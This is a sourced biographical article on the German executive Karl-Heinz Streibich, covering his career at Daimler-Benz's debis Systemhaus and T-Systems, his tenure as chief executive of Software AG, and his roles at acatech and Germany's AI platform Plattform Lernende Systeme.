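# Karl-Heinz Streibich: from Software AG to acatech and Germany's AI platform

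## Education and early career, 1981 to 2003

Karl-Heinz Streibich (born 1952) is a German engineer and manager who ran the business software company Software AG from 2003 to 2018. From 2018 to 2022 he was one of the two presidents of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises policymakers and the public on technology. From July 2018 he also co-chaired Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), a network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence that the federal research ministry launched in 2017. From 1981 until he joined Software AG, he worked in computing and IT services, mostly within the Daimler-Benz group.

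A German stock company has two boards, and Streibich has served on both kinds. The management board (*Vorstand*) consists of the executives who run the business, and its chair is the chief executive. The supervisory board (*Aufsichtsrat*) appoints and oversees them. Software AG (2003) announced that its supervisory board had chosen Streibich as chief executive. Karl-Heinz Achinger, who had been acting chief executive since the previous December, then returned to his post as deputy chairman of the supervisory board.

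Before 2003, Streibich rose to the top level of two limited companies (GmbH), debis Systemhaus and T-Systems. The executives of a GmbH form a *Geschäftsführung*, which English-language CVs translate as "managing board", "board of management" or "board of directors". In Streibich's case, all three terms refer to the company's executives. Biographies that call him chairman of debis Systemhaus mean that he was its chief executive.

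### Offenburg, Dow and ITT

Streibich studied communications engineering (*Nachrichtentechnik*) at the Hochschule für Technik in Offenburg, a university of applied sciences in south-west Germany, and earned an engineering diploma, the Dipl.-Ing. (FH). The fullest dated list of his jobs is *Karl-Heinz Streibich* (2026), a CV from Siemens Healthineers, the medical technology company where he has sat on the supervisory board since 2018. It gives no year for the diploma, and its first dated entry is 1981, when he was 28.

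That year he joined Dow Chemical, the American chemicals group, at Rheinmünster on the Upper Rhine. He stayed until 1984 and headed what the CV calls the "Computerization Team"; the German version, Siemens Healthineers' *Karl-Heinz Streibich* (2026), adds "Software Development" to the title. Neither version describes the team's work. It is less clear whether he led the team from the start. Siemens Healthineers' undated web biography, *Karl-Heinz Streibich*, says he started his career at Dow, "where he also headed" the team, so he could have had an earlier job there. Some other accounts have him starting as a software development engineer. The CV gives one title for all three years and is probably the safer guide.

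In 1984 he moved to Britain and switched to marketing, working for ITT Industries, part of an American conglomerate that had grown out of the telephone business. His CV lists him as head of marketing operations until 1987. The website biography lists him as both product marketing manager and head of marketing operations for Europe, which is consistent with the CV if he held the posts in that order. The Wall Street Transcript's *Karl-Heinz Streibich*, a note accompanying a February 2005 interview with him, places the job in London.

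He returned to Germany in 1987 to head the PC systems division of ITT-SEL in Stuttgart, a telecommunications equipment maker that later became Alcatel SEL. Judging by his job titles, this was the first time he ran a product business. He held the job for two years.

### Daimler-Benz and debis Systemhaus

Streibich joined Daimler-Benz in 1989, when the carmaker also controlled the electrical group AEG. His first post was at AEG's office-machine company, AEG Olympia Office. There he again ran a personal computer business, as head of the global PC division according to the Siemens Healthineers biography. He also belonged to the company's "extended" management, a rank The Wall Street Transcript describes as deputy member of the board.

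Streibich next moved within the group to debis Systemhaus, where he held management posts in two subsidiaries from 1992. Daimler-Benz had formed the company in 1990 to supply IT services to the whole group, according to ITWeb's *Deutsche Telekom takes foothold in South African IT market* (2000). He chaired the management of debis Systemhaus DCS (Distributed Computing Services) and was head of sales and services at debis Systemhaus CCS (Computer and Communications Services). The order and length of these two jobs are unclear because his CV covers 1989 to 1996 in a single block.

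In 1996 he joined the management of the parent company, debis Systemhaus GmbH. None of the published CVs specifies which part of the business he was responsible for between then and 2000. Tech Monitor described the company in 1999 as an IT services business worth 4.4 billion Deutschmarks (about €2.2 billion), with record results for 1998 and ambitions to join the leading global providers. Revenue rose by 31 percent in 1999, to €2.9 billion, according to The Auto Channel's *DaimlerChrysler's Subsidiary debis Systemhaus and Deutsche Telekom Combine IT Activities* (2000), which reproduces a press release from the company's owner. The company had more than 20,000 employees, and only a quarter of its revenue still came from DaimlerChrysler, as the group was called after its merger with the American car maker Chrysler. Within a decade, the former in-house supplier had come to rely mainly on outside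 customers, which made it possible for DaimlerChrysler to sell it.

### How Deutsche Telekom bought the company

Rumours of a sale surfaced in May 1999, when the newspaper *Die Welt* reported that Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone monopoly, would pay 11 billion Deutschmarks (about €5.6 billion). Both companies denied it, according to Tech Monitor. On 27 March 2000 they announced a deal that would give Telekom 50.1 percent of debis Systemhaus and leave DaimlerChrysler with 49.9 percent.

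According to Computerworld's *Deutsche Telekom take over Debis Systemhaus* (2000), Telekom wanted debis Systemhaus's worldwide data network as well as its consulting and software business, and expected the network to make expanding its own global networks faster and cheaper. DaimlerChrysler's chairman, Jürgen Schrempp, said that Telekom would develop debis Systemhaus as one of its core businesses. Klaus Mangold, who headed debis, the services arm to which the systems house belonged, planned to concentrate on financial and mobility services.

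The Federal Cartel Office approved the purchase without conditions in September 2000, and Telekom took its stake in October. The price was €4.6 billion, which Telekom paid in cash for new shares issued by debis Systemhaus, according to Deutsche Telekom's annual report, *Das Geschäftsjahr 2000*. The money therefore went to debis Systemhaus, and DaimlerChrysler received none of it directly.

DaimlerChrysler was to be paid later, under a contract that gave it an option, valid until 1 January 2005, to make Telekom buy the remaining 49.9 percent. From 1 January 2002, Telekom could exercise its own option to take over the company. According to Deutsche Telekom, DaimlerChrysler exercised its option first, with effect from that day. By the end of March 2002, Telekom owned the whole company.

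The price of the remaining 49.9 percent is harder to establish. Before the sale closed, Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 8129* reported that DaimlerChrysler hoped to raise €4.6 billion. That figure is plausible because, if €4.6 billion bought 50.1 percent in 2000, the whole company (including the new cash) was worth about €9.2 billion, and 49.9 percent of that is again about €4.6 billion. DaimlerChrysler's *2002 Results Press Conference* (2003) gives a gain of €2.48 billion over the stake's book value, which doesn't establish the price either.

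### Building T-Systems

Deutsche Telekom founded T-Systems International, a new company for corporate customers, on 1 October 2000, according to its *25 years T-Systems*. It presented the company to the press in January 2001 and opened it for business that February. The new company combined debis Systemhaus, renamed T-Systems ITS, with several of Telekom's own units, including its computer services subsidiary DeTeCSM, its development company T-Nova and its data communications business. At the launch, Deutsche Telekom put the company at 37,000 employees and about €11 billion in revenue, which made it the second-largest systems house in Europe. More than half of the employees, roughly 20,500, came from debis Systemhaus.

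When T-Systems launched, Deutsche Telekom used the two-board structure to keep control of its subsidiary. Josef Brauner, a member of Deutsche Telekom's management board, chaired the supervisory board of T-Systems, and Christian Hufnagl chaired its management. Streibich was one of five other managing directors and was responsible for "Service Lines".

T-Systems was divided into business lines and service lines, according to the chapter *The divisions* in Deutsche Telekom's annual report for 2001. Seven business lines each served one industry, such as manufacturing, financial services or public administration and healthcare, and put together complete systems for its customers. The service lines developed and produced the components for those systems. Each line was responsible for its own results. Completed projects included software that let DaimlerChrysler engineers at 22 sites in six countries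 design vehicles together, and an administrative network for the state of Baden-Württemberg with more than 65,000 users.

By the time of that annual report, T-Systems' management had divided the service lines between an IT department and a telecommunications department. Streibich evidently headed the IT department, since Software AG later described him as having had international responsibility for IT services, and the Siemens Healthineers biography lists him as head of IT activities. The department covered systems integration (making separate programs and machines work together), computing and desktop services, and a network of 37 data centres that Telekom called Europe's largest. These centres ran systems and supported users at some 211,000 workstations with business software from the German company SAP.

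### His part in the merger

During the merger, Streibich chaired the management of debis Systemhaus, the company that Telekom was absorbing, while also sitting in the management of T-Systems, the company that absorbed it. He became deputy chairman at T-Systems. The sources, including the machinery maker Dürr's CV, *Short biography Karl-Heinz Streibich*, list both posts but differ on the dates.

| Source | Chair of debis Systemhaus | Deputy chair of T-Systems |
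| --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens Healthineers, CV of April 2026 | 2001–2003 | 2001–2003 |
| Siemens Healthineers, website biography | 2000–2003 | 2000–2003 |
| Dürr | from 2000 | 2000–2003 |
| The Wall Street Transcript | 2000–2002 | no dates |

The accounts may differ on T-Systems because the company existed legally from October 2000 but did business only from February 2001. The dated CV gives 2001, which is the better year to use, particularly since the list of managers that Deutsche Telekom published at the launch names Streibich without a deputy's title. He may well have received the title later. The debis chairmanship is harder to date. Three of the four accounts make him chairman by 2000, and Software AG wrote in 2003, when the events were recent, that he oversaw the merger as chairman "between 2000 and 2002".

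The Wall Street Transcript credits Streibich with "the decisive role" in the merger. That is a strong claim for a short note printed alongside an interview with a sitting chief executive, and the note gives no particulars. Software AG, which also had every reason to present its new chief executive well, said more modestly in its announcement that he "oversaw" the merger. The sale itself was a matter for the owners. Schrempp and Mangold explained the deal in the press release of March 2000, and Brauner and Hufnagl spoke for T-Systems at the launch. Streibich's posts do suggest that he had a leading part in the integration that followed, since he headed the larger of the merging businesses and had a seat in the management of the company it was joining.

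Some of that integration was in his field. Telekom reported savings from closing and combining data centres, and expected more from joint purchasing and IT services. The financial results don't clearly show how well the merger went. In 2001, T-Systems had revenue of €13.8 billion and 41,528 employees. Its operating earnings before depreciation, adjusted for one-off items, nearly doubled from €520 million in 2000 to €1,024 million in 2001. But Telekom had owned its majority in debis Systemhaus for only the last three months of 2000, so part of the increase probably comes from including the company for a full year. T-Systems also lost €289 million before tax in 2001. These figures cover the whole division, including the telecommunications side, which Streibich did not run.

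He left T-Systems in 2003 for Software AG, where he took over as chief executive on 1 October.

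## Chief executive of Software AG, 2003 to 2018

The company that Streibich joined in October 2003 had been shrinking for two years. Revenue fell from €588.5 million in 2001 to €422.2 million in 2003, according to Software AG's *Annual Report 2004*, and the share price dropped from €82.66 at the end of 2000 to €9.01 two years later. Shareholders received no dividend for 2002 or 2003. Still, the company wasn't close to collapse. Software AG (2004) reported €74.2 million in cash, no bank debt and a net loss of only €3.4 million for 2003, after the cost of a large round of job cuts. (Under the international accounting rules that it adopted a year later, the loss became a profit of €7.1 million.)

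The bigger problem was Software AG's dependence on two old products. Adabas, launched in 1971, is a database for mainframes, the large central computers on which banks, insurers and public authorities run their core systems. Natural, launched in 1979, is a programming language and toolset for writing applications that use Adabas. Customers who had spent decades building software with these products had good reason to stay, and they paid annual maintenance fees, which made up about 45 percent of the company's revenue in 2003.

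New customers were harder to find, because most of the industry had settled on databases that use SQL, a standard query language, and Adabas was not designed around it. Streibich told The CEO Magazine that he had found "more or less a one-product company" whose database had reached the limits of its growth. This was only a slight exaggeration, since Adabas and Natural brought in 63 percent of licence revenue in the first nine months of 2003, according to Software AG (2003). EntireX, which connects programs running on different systems, contributed 15 percent, and Tamino, a database for the data format XML, contributed 8 percent.

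Software AG did much of the cost-cutting before Streibich took over. ITWeb (2003) reported that the company had cut 300 full-time jobs by the end of June 2003, as part of a restructuring that would save €55 million a year from 2004. Streibich added a smaller programme in December, which was expected to save about €20 million a year from 2005. The rise in profit during his first full year therefore owes a good deal to the previous management's decisions.

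### Old products, new business

Streibich began by visiting about 80 customers. He said they wanted to modernise their existing systems rather than buy complex new applications. In December 2003 he reorganised the company around two business lines. Enterprise Transaction Systems (ETS) covered Adabas, Natural and other mainframe software, and XML Business Integration covered EntireX and Tamino. Software AG stopped developing products that fitted neither line and cut its research and development staff by 35 percent in early 2004.

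From there he planned to expand into "adjacent technology", his term for products that existing customers could use alongside Adabas. Customers typically ran software from many suppliers, so the company would first sell them integration software to connect those programs. Next would come business process management software, used to map, run and monitor a process that passes through several systems, such as handling an insurance claim. The last step would be software for analysing the resulting data.

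Sales of the old products gave him time to do this. In 2004, licence revenue from ETS rose by 12 percent to €85.9 million, while revenue from XML licences stayed flat at €26.1 million. Operating profit before one-off items rose by 42 percent, and the company proposed its first dividend in three years. ETS revenue kept growing for most of the decade, from €357.4 million in 2006 to €420.0 million in 2010, according to Software AG's *Annual Report 2010*.

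At the end of Streibich's tenure, Software AG's older products, Adabas and Natural, were still more profitable than its newer software. They earned €156.5 million on revenue of €223.7 million in 2017, a margin of 70 percent, according to the company's *2017 Annual Report*. The newer line had twice the revenue but earned slightly less, €150.9 million, at a margin of 33 percent.

### webMethods and IDS Scheer

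By 2007 Streibich had set a target of €1 billion in revenue by 2011, about double the 2006 figure. Software AG could not meet that target with integration software it developed itself, so he bought competitors and companies in related markets.

The first large purchase was webMethods, an American integration software company with annual revenue of about $208 million. On 5 April 2007, Software AG (2007) announced a cash offer of $9.15 a share, or about $546 million, and it completed the deal by early June. According to ITBusiness.ca, Streibich told reporters that the merged company could become the world leader in business process management and in service-oriented architecture, a way of building large systems from reusable components that call on one another. The purchase quickly shifted the company's balance toward its newer business line, whose revenue rose from €125.6 million in 2006 to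 €315.7 million in 2008.

In July 2009 Software AG agreed to buy about 48 percent of IDS Scheer from its founder, August-Wilhelm Scheer, and Alexander Pocsay. It offered all shareholders €15 a share, which valued IDS Scheer at around €487 million, according to Software AG (2009). By 23 September it had secured more than 75 percent of the shares, and the legal merger took effect in December 2010. Software AG wanted ARIS, a well-known program for drawing and analysing business processes, and IDS Scheer's customers, who would more than double its customer base.

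Software AG mostly acquired a consulting firm when it bought IDS Scheer. The market research company Forrester noted in *Software AG takes over IDS Scheer* that licensed software supplied only 19 percent of IDS Scheer's revenue, which was €399 million in 2008. Forrester thought this explained the relatively low price. Software AG paid about 1.2 times annual revenue for IDS Scheer, compared with 2.6 times for webMethods.

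The purchase got Streibich to his target. Software AG (2011) announced that revenue had passed €1 billion in 2010, a year ahead of plan. But almost all of the growth in 2009 came from the acquisition. Revenue rose by 18 percent that year to €847.4 million, of which IDS Scheer contributed €126.5 million in just over four months, according to Software AG's *Revenue up 18 percent to €847.4 million*. Without IDS Scheer, revenue would have been €720.9 million, about the same as the €720.6 million of 2008, which was still respectable in a deep recession.

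### The executives who left

Each merger led to the departure of a senior manager. Dave Mitchell, who had run webMethods, left some months after its sale. In August 2010 Peter Kürpick, the chief product officer, resigned with immediate effect, although his contract ran until 2013. Forrester called his departure surprising and suggested that Streibich's way of running a merger "may involve dramatic disruptions" at the top of the company.

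Kürpick was a serious loss. Forrester credited him with turning an outdated mainframe business into a leading integration supplier, and with combining the webMethods products and Software AG's own into a single set that worked together. Wolfram Jost from IDS Scheer took over his responsibilities. Jost had been responsible for ARIS, which brought in €17 million in the first quarter of 2009. He now managed products that brought in well over €100 million a quarter. Forrester thought the new four-member management board balanced financial discipline and product strategy well, but warned against further upheaval.

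In his letter to shareholders for 2010, Streibich wrote that the acquisition had gone "according to plan" and didn't mention Kürpick. The upheaval that Forrester feared did not follow, at least in the most important posts. At the end of 2017, Jost was still chief technology officer, and Arnd Zinnhardt, who had become chief financial officer before Streibich arrived, was still in office.

Forrester's other warning has proved more accurate. The mainframe products still supplied 45 percent of Software AG's product revenue in 2010, and Forrester saw modernising them as the company's best chance of growth without acquisitions. Software AG did not announce such a programme until 2016, when it promised to develop and support Adabas and Natural until 2050 and beyond. By then, revenue from the mainframe products had fallen by a third since 2010.

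### Data analysis and connected machines

After 2010 Streibich made smaller acquisitions, mainly in data analysis. In 2011 Software AG bought Terracotta, whose software keeps large amounts of data in a computer's working memory, where programs can search it within microseconds. It later bought Apama, software that looks for patterns in data as it arrives, such as payments or sensor readings. It also bought Zementis, which supplied tools for putting machine learning and predictive models to use. In 2017 Software AG set up a scientific advisory board, whose topics included artificial intelligence and blockchain.

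Software AG entered the Internet of Things, the networking of physical devices, by buying Cumulocity in March 2017. Cumulocity's cloud service connects machines and sensors, manages them remotely and passes their data to a customer's business software. The purchase fitted well with Streibich's original strategy of integrating systems, which it extended to factory machines.

It also gave Software AG something to offer German machine builders, who were looking for a way into Industrie 4.0, Germany's programme for connecting factories and machines through software and data. In September 2017 Software AG and four manufacturers announced a joint venture named ADAMOS (Adaptive Manufacturing Open Solutions). The partners were the machine tool maker DMG MORI, the optics group ZEISS, the electronics equipment maker ASM PT and Dürr, on whose supervisory board Streibich sat. The five held equal stakes,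 and the venture started on 1 October with about 200 experts, according to DMG MORI's *World market leaders combine strengths in ADAMOS* (2017).

ADAMOS offered machine builders a shared platform that each could sell under its own name. A manufacturer would connect its machines to the platform and give the screens its own design. Its customers could run the system in the cloud or on their own servers. Developers from the partner companies would work together on applications for common tasks, such as planning production or predicting when a part needs maintenance. A medium-sized machine builder could then offer digital services without paying for an entire platform, and its customers would keep control of their data.

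The founders described the platform as open and non-proprietary, and said it would free machine builders from dependence on outside software suppliers. That was true for the five owners, but a company that joined later as a partner would still rely on a platform owned by others, including a software supplier. Streibich said that Software AG's contribution rested on more than €1 billion of investment in its technology, so the company plainly expected to earn something from it.

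Two more manufacturers, ENGEL and KARL MAYER, had joined by the time Software AG published its annual report in early 2018. The partners were still far from their stated aim of a global industry standard. Software AG had also hedged its position, as Siemens had decided at the end of 2017 to use parts of Cumulocity in its own platform for connected devices, MindSphere.

### The results, tested

The table compares his starting point with the year of highest revenue and his last full year. The figures come from the company's annual reports for 2004 and 2017, except for the licence shares, which are from its report on the first nine months of 2003. Software AG did not split its total revenue between old and new products for 2003, so the licence shares are the nearest equivalent.

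| | 2003 | 2010 | 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | €420.0m | €1,119.5m | €879.0m |
| Operating margin (EBIT) | 2% (14% before restructuring) | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| Adabas and Natural | 63% of licences | €355.4m | €223.7m |
| Newer software | 30% of licences | €321.5m | €455.4m |
| Consulting and services | €122.9m | €442.6m | €199.9m |
| Employees (full-time equivalent) | 2,577 | 5,644 | 4,596 |

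During his tenure, Streibich doubled revenue and made a barely profitable company very profitable. Nearly all the growth came before 2011. Revenue fell by 21 percent between 2010 and 2017, with a low of €857.8 million in 2014.

Consulting accounts for all of that fall. Its revenue dropped by €243 million, while revenue from the newer software rose by €134 million and revenue from Adabas and Natural fell by €132 million. Software AG had shed more than half of the consulting business that grew so much with IDS Scheer, and its operating margin was slightly higher at the end than in 2010. Shrinking a consulting business is easier to defend than losing software customers, but seven years of work on new products, including several acquisitions, did little more than replace the revenue lost from the old ones.

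The newer business overtook the older one in 2010 or 2011, depending on how revenue is counted. When the company published its 2010 results, it said that the newer line had become its main source of revenue for the first time, according to Al Bawaba's *Software AG reports record results for fiscal year 2010*, but that count included services. On the later basis used in the table, the newer line did not overtake Adabas and Natural until 2011. By 2017 it made up two thirds of software revenue.

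In 2013 the supervisory board extended Streibich's contract to 31 July 2018, and Software AG's *Vorstandsmandat verlängert* set out his goal of about €1 billion in revenue from the newer line by 2018, up from €384.7 million in 2012. That required growth of roughly 17 percent a year, but the line grew by about 3 percent a year, reaching €455.4 million in 2017.

Andreas Bereczky, who chaired the supervisory board, said in 2013 that the company needed continuity at the top during its transformation. When he announced Streibich's successor, he credited Streibich with "the biggest transformation in its nearly 50-year history" and with building a second robust division, IT-Online reported. The figures support his claim about the second division but give much less support to the growth plan he had endorsed in 2013.

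Software AG responded to doubts about growth by pointing to profit and the Internet of Things. It said its results for the last quarter of 2017 confirmed its "growing relevance in the global IT market". Streibich called 2017 one of the most successful years in the company's history and forecast that cloud and Internet of Things revenue would grow by 70 to 100 percent in 2018.

His letter gave a more favorable picture of 2017 than the accounts printed with it. He wrote that both software lines had grown that year, but revenue from Adabas and Natural fell by 5 percent over the year and grew only in the last quarter. He also wrote that the newer line had grown by 5 percent at constant exchange rates, while the report's table of key figures lists 3 percent.

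### Policy work and *The Digital Enterprise*

Streibich treated lobbying for the German software industry as part of his job. Software AG's mission statement for 2010 included strengthening the industry through "active software politics", and in that year's letter to shareholders he called software the "mechanical engineering of the 21st century". He argued that most German software companies were too small by international standards and that the country needed a strong regional cluster and a consistent software policy.

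He could make this case in several industry and government bodies. He sat on the executive committee of Bitkom, the trade association for Germany's digital industry, with senior managers from Deutsche Telekom, SAP and IBM. At the Chancellor's IT summit, a meeting of government and industry on digital policy, he co-chaired the group on digital administration and public IT. He also co-founded the Software Cluster, an alliance for business software. In January 2010 the cluster won recognition as a technology hub in a competition sponsored by the federal research ministry, with its project "Software Innovation for the Digital Enterprise".

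These roles closely matched his company's commercial interests. Public authorities were among Software AG's main customers, and the company was already selling software for online government services before the summit group existed. In 2004, for example, the German city of Gießen chose its software to speed up building permits. Streibich therefore knew the subject well, but he was also advising on a market in which his company sold.

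The same overlap appears in his 2014 book, *The Digital Enterprise: The Moves and Motives of the Digital Leaders*. Its title had been Software AG's slogan for years, and the company explained the reasoning behind it in the annual report for 2010. Software AG argued that in many industries products no longer distinguish one supplier from another, so companies compete on how well their processes work. A company that wants to change a process quickly can't rebuild the underlying programs each time, so it should separate the process from the programs, using a neutral layer of software to direct the process across its existing systems.

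This makes sense as advice to a company with decades of accumulated software, but it also described what Software AG sold. Software AG even predicted that the market for process innovation would outgrow the market for enterprise resource planning, the standard business software for which SAP is known. Its own sales of process and integration software never came near that kind of growth.

### The succession

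In early 2018 the supervisory board named Sanjay Brahmawar as the next chief executive, with a five-year term from 1 August. Brahmawar, then 47, was responsible for worldwide revenue at IBM's Watson Internet of Things business in Munich, experience that suited Software AG's newest line. Streibich, at 65, had reached the recommended age limit, according to BusinessTech's *Software AG names Sanjay Brahmawar as CEO* (2018). The contract he had received in 2013 ended on 31 July 2018.

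He left on that day, after almost 15 years. He had already succeeded Henning Kagermann as a president of acatech on 8 May, at a ceremony in Berlin that Chancellor Angela Merkel opened (acatech, *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues and expand the NPE*, 2018).

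## acatech president and co-chair of Germany's AI platform, 2018 to 2022

acatech has one president from industry and one from science because its membership is divided in the same way. The scientists are its Members, whom the academy invites on the strength of their research. There were 540 of them at the end of 2018. Companies take part through the Senate, which then had more than 100 people from business, associations, government and the large research organisations. According to acatech's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), senators advise on strategy and pass on proposals from industry. Streibich was a senator while he ran Software AG, and his successor, Sanjay Brahmawar, joined the Senate in 2018.

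The Executive Board (*Präsidium*) runs the academy and elects both presidents. It consists of up to twelve scientists, up to six senators and the managing director (acatech, 2022). Scientists can therefore outvote industry even in electing the industry president.

The post is unpaid. Streibich told the president of bdvb, a German association of economists, that he had flatly rejected the idea of a salary when it came up at the academy. The interview, *Wir brauchen die Aufklärung 2.0* ("We need Enlightenment 2.0"), appeared in bdvb aktuell. It is undated, but the two men discuss how to avoid a second shutdown during the coronavirus pandemic, which suggests it dates from 2020.

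Companies supply only a small part of acatech's money. Its income in 2018 was €12.3 million, including €1.2 million in private project funding. The federal government and the states gave €3.75 million in basic funding, and another €5.7 million was public money for specific projects. Software AG was one of several dozen company donors, along with SAP, IBM, Google and Huawei.

### Succeeding Henning Kagermann

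Streibich succeeded Kagermann, who had completed two terms, in May 2018. Like Streibich, Kagermann had run a German software company, as chief executive of SAP from 2003 to 2009. According to acatech, Dieter Spath, the president from science, praised Streibich's industry experience at the handover ceremony and said that he had put many of acatech's ideas into practice at Software AG. Spath then played a jazz duet with August-Wilhelm Scheer, whose company Streibich had bought in 2009.

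Chancellor Merkel complained in her speech that Germany, once among the leaders in AI, was now discovering that it had "fallen behind" in putting the technology to widespread use. Streibich said he wanted a climate for innovation "in which society moulds technological progress for the benefit of humanity".

Some accounts date his presidency from 2017, which can't be the year he took office but could be the year he was elected. acatech's report of the ceremony does not give an election date. The invitation already named him as Kagermann's successor (acatech, 2018), so the academy had chosen him before May. It is hard to guess how long before from its usual practice. The board elected Siegfried Russwurm in November 2025, more than four months before he took office (acatech, 2025), whereas Jan Wörner took office on the day of his election in March 2021 (acatech, 2021).

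The 2017 date may also come from confusing Streibich with Spath, who became president on 8 February of that year, according to Fraunhofer IAO's *Dieter Spath is new acatech president* (2017). Streibich's CV from Siemens Healthineers also gives 2018 as the start of his co-presidency.

### Where the platform came from

Plattform Lernende Systeme was already operating when Streibich arrived. The idea for it came from the High-Tech Forum, a 20-member committee from industry, science and society that advised the federal government on innovation policy between 2015 and 2017. One of the forum's eight expert groups dealt with autonomous systems, which are machines that can make decisions without a human operator, such as self-driving cars. More than 60 experts took part in the group, and Kagermann was their spokesman.

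In March 2017 Kagermann and Reimund Neugebauer, president of the Fraunhofer research organisation, handed the group's report to Merkel and the research minister, Johanna Wanka, at the CeBIT trade fair. The experts thought Germany could become a leading supplier of autonomous systems because it was strong in AI, industrial automation, sensors and mechatronics. They also warned that the technology could eliminate jobs and even increase traffic, and wanted an early public debate. Wanka replied that her ministry would set up a platform to move the work forward. It did so at the end of 2017, at the suggestion of acatech and the expert group.

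Streibich probably had no significant part in founding the platform. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Autonomous Systems*, a press release about the handover, names Kagermann, Neugebauer and the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster but not Streibich. More than 60 experts were involved, so his absence proves little. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Change to joint leadership*, which announced his appointment as co-chair, is better evidence. It lists his achievements in digital business and describes how the platform began, without connecting the two. If he had helped to found the platform, this was the obvious place to mention it.

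### How the platform works

The platform's experts, all unpaid, belong to seven working groups. Four of the groups deal with questions that affect every use of AI:

- technology and data science
- the future of work and human-machine interaction
- IT security, privacy, law and ethics
- innovation and business models

The other three cover transport, health care, and environments too dangerous for people. An office at acatech coordinates the groups, which write discussion papers, guidelines and recommendations.

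Above them is a steering committee, which decides on the platform's strategy and topics. The research ministry appoints its members from business and science. Besides the two co-chairs, acatech's *Lernende Systeme* lists ten members, seven from companies such as Bosch, Continental and Infineon, and three from research. The list seems to combine different years, since Streibich appears in it as a former president but Anja Karliczek is still minister, so it is only a rough guide to the committee he co-chaired.

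According to published descriptions, the committee as a whole makes the decisions, and none of these descriptions mentions a veto or other special right for a co-chair. The co-chairs lead the meetings and speak for the platform in public. The research institute fortiss reported that the platform would appoint new working group heads under their chairmanship.

The platform has an advisory role. At the committee's fourth meeting, on 30 October 2018, Streibich, Karliczek and the other members discussed the federal government's AI strategy shortly before its publication. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the committee advised on the content and proposed ways to develop it. None of the published accounts identifies a passage in the strategy that changed because of this advice.

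### How Streibich became co-chair

The research minister and an acatech president have chaired the steering committee together since 2017 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). Spath was the first acatech president to do so. Streibich joined him as acatech president in May 2018, so either could co-chair the committee, and Spath handed the role to Streibich in July. As co-chair with Karliczek, Streibich took on "the remit of business expert".

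He therefore qualified for the job as acatech's president, without needing a reputation in AI research. The academy had chosen him because it wanted a senior figure from industry. The platform's announcement justified his appointment on similar grounds, citing his years at Software AG, the company's Industrie 4.0 platform, and his work for Bitkom and the Chancellor's IT summit.

Streibich did not leave Software AG, which sold machine-learning tools, until the end of July, so for up to a few weeks he both headed the company and co-chaired the government's AI network. The overlap was too short to matter much in itself, but after leaving he would still have had the business outlook for which the platform had chosen him.

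### The map, the scenarios and the reports

The platform published its best-known product, an online map of AI applications in Germany, at the government's Digital Summit in Nuremberg in December 2018. The map had more than 550 entries by the time acatech wrote its annual report. In May 2019 the platform added about 90 research institutes. Users could filter the applications by industry, region, field of use and type of technology, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2019).

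The map helps companies looking for a research partner, as Streibich said it was meant to. It is a poor measure of how widely Germany uses AI, because companies and universities volunteer by filling in a questionnaire and the map includes projects still under trial as well as systems in regular use.

The platform also wrote application scenarios describing how people might use AI in the near future. Early ones dealt with cancer treatment and rescue operations. In October 2018, the steering committee decided to take them to the summit to give the public something concrete to discuss. A progress report of almost 100 pages followed in December 2020, with examples from research and industry, guest articles and interviews with the platform's experts.

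### "AI Made in Germany"

The slogan most closely linked with the platform in these years was "AI Made in Germany", which the platform wanted to stand for high-quality AI and serious attention to ethical problems. Streibich and Spath used the phrase in the foreword they both signed for acatech's 2018 annual report. The two presidents argued that Germany could produce "global digital champions" by combining its industrial strength with the platform economy, in which companies such as online marketplaces earn money by connecting users and suppliers. They also called for a European network for exchanging data under common rules.

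Streibich himself said at the Digital Summit that industry could develop digital platforms and AI more easily than the digital world could develop industrial solutions. acatech paraphrased this remark in its annual report without giving his reasons. In the same chapter, acatech points out that German industry has long experience with AI and holds valuable data from practical use. Presumably he meant that a machine builder already understands its machines and customers and can acquire the software skills, while a software company would have to learn engineering from scratch.

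His experience at Software AG only partly supports this argument. The machine builders in ADAMOS knew their customers, but they relied on Software AG for the underlying technology. Siemens, which had far greater resources, had also turned to Software AG. Industrial companies could enter the digital business, but these did so by working with a software company or buying from one.

Streibich's view of Germany's starting position varied. In the annual report he said the country now had to turn "Germany's technological leadership in the field of artificial intelligence" into useful applications. On 21 May 2019, when the platform extended its map, he was more careful, saying that German AI research had been well placed internationally for many years and that the task was to build it up into world-class research and carry the results into business. This second view is closer to Merkel's complaint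 of the year before, and is a better argument for a platform whose main purpose is to bring researchers and companies together.

### Public consent

According to acatech, Streibich told an audience when he was a senator, before he became president, that trust in technologies, business models and companies was especially important for economic growth. As co-chair, he developed this into a view about who should decide on the use of AI.

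In his fullest statement, on 16 November 2020, Streibich said that new technologies are only worthwhile if people can judge their opportunities and risks and then either accept and shape their use or make an informed decision to reject them (quoted in Plattform Lernende Systeme, *Zukunftsfähig mit KI*, 2020). Two weeks later he said that society had to keep discussing how to use AI and which changes it was prepared to accept in return (Plattform Lernende Systeme, *KI gestalten*, 2020).

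Streibich's mention of refusal is notable because he co-chaired a body that exists partly to make Germany a leading supplier of AI. But later in the same November statement he called public understanding the precondition for trust and acceptance, which makes it sound as if informed people will normally agree.

Streibich took a similar line in the *bdvb aktuell* interview. He observed that everyone wants better mobile coverage but nobody wants an antenna nearby, and that the same goes for renewable energy and wind turbines. acatech was planning a large project on the problem. He asked how to get individuals to accept things that the public supports in general, but not whether the objectors might have a point.

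### Digital sovereignty

The November 2020 press release accompanied a position paper by the whole steering committee on resilience and digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to choose and control the digital technology it depends on. The committee recommended European data spaces, in which organisations exchange data under common rules while keeping control of their own, and independent cloud infrastructure spread over several sites. It also supported certification for AI systems that are lawful, ethical and robust against faults and manipulation, as long as the rules weren't so heavy that they held back innovation.

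Streibich was much blunter when he spoke for himself. In *bdvb aktuell* he said that Germany was proud of its roads and bridges but had neglected its digital infrastructure: networks, cloud services, applications and data spaces. He thought Germany was at least as far behind in these as China had been in industrialisation ten years earlier. He said that Europe had no counterweight to the United States, and asked who could guarantee that Washington would never threaten to switch off Microsoft or Google unless Germany gave up Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline from Russia.

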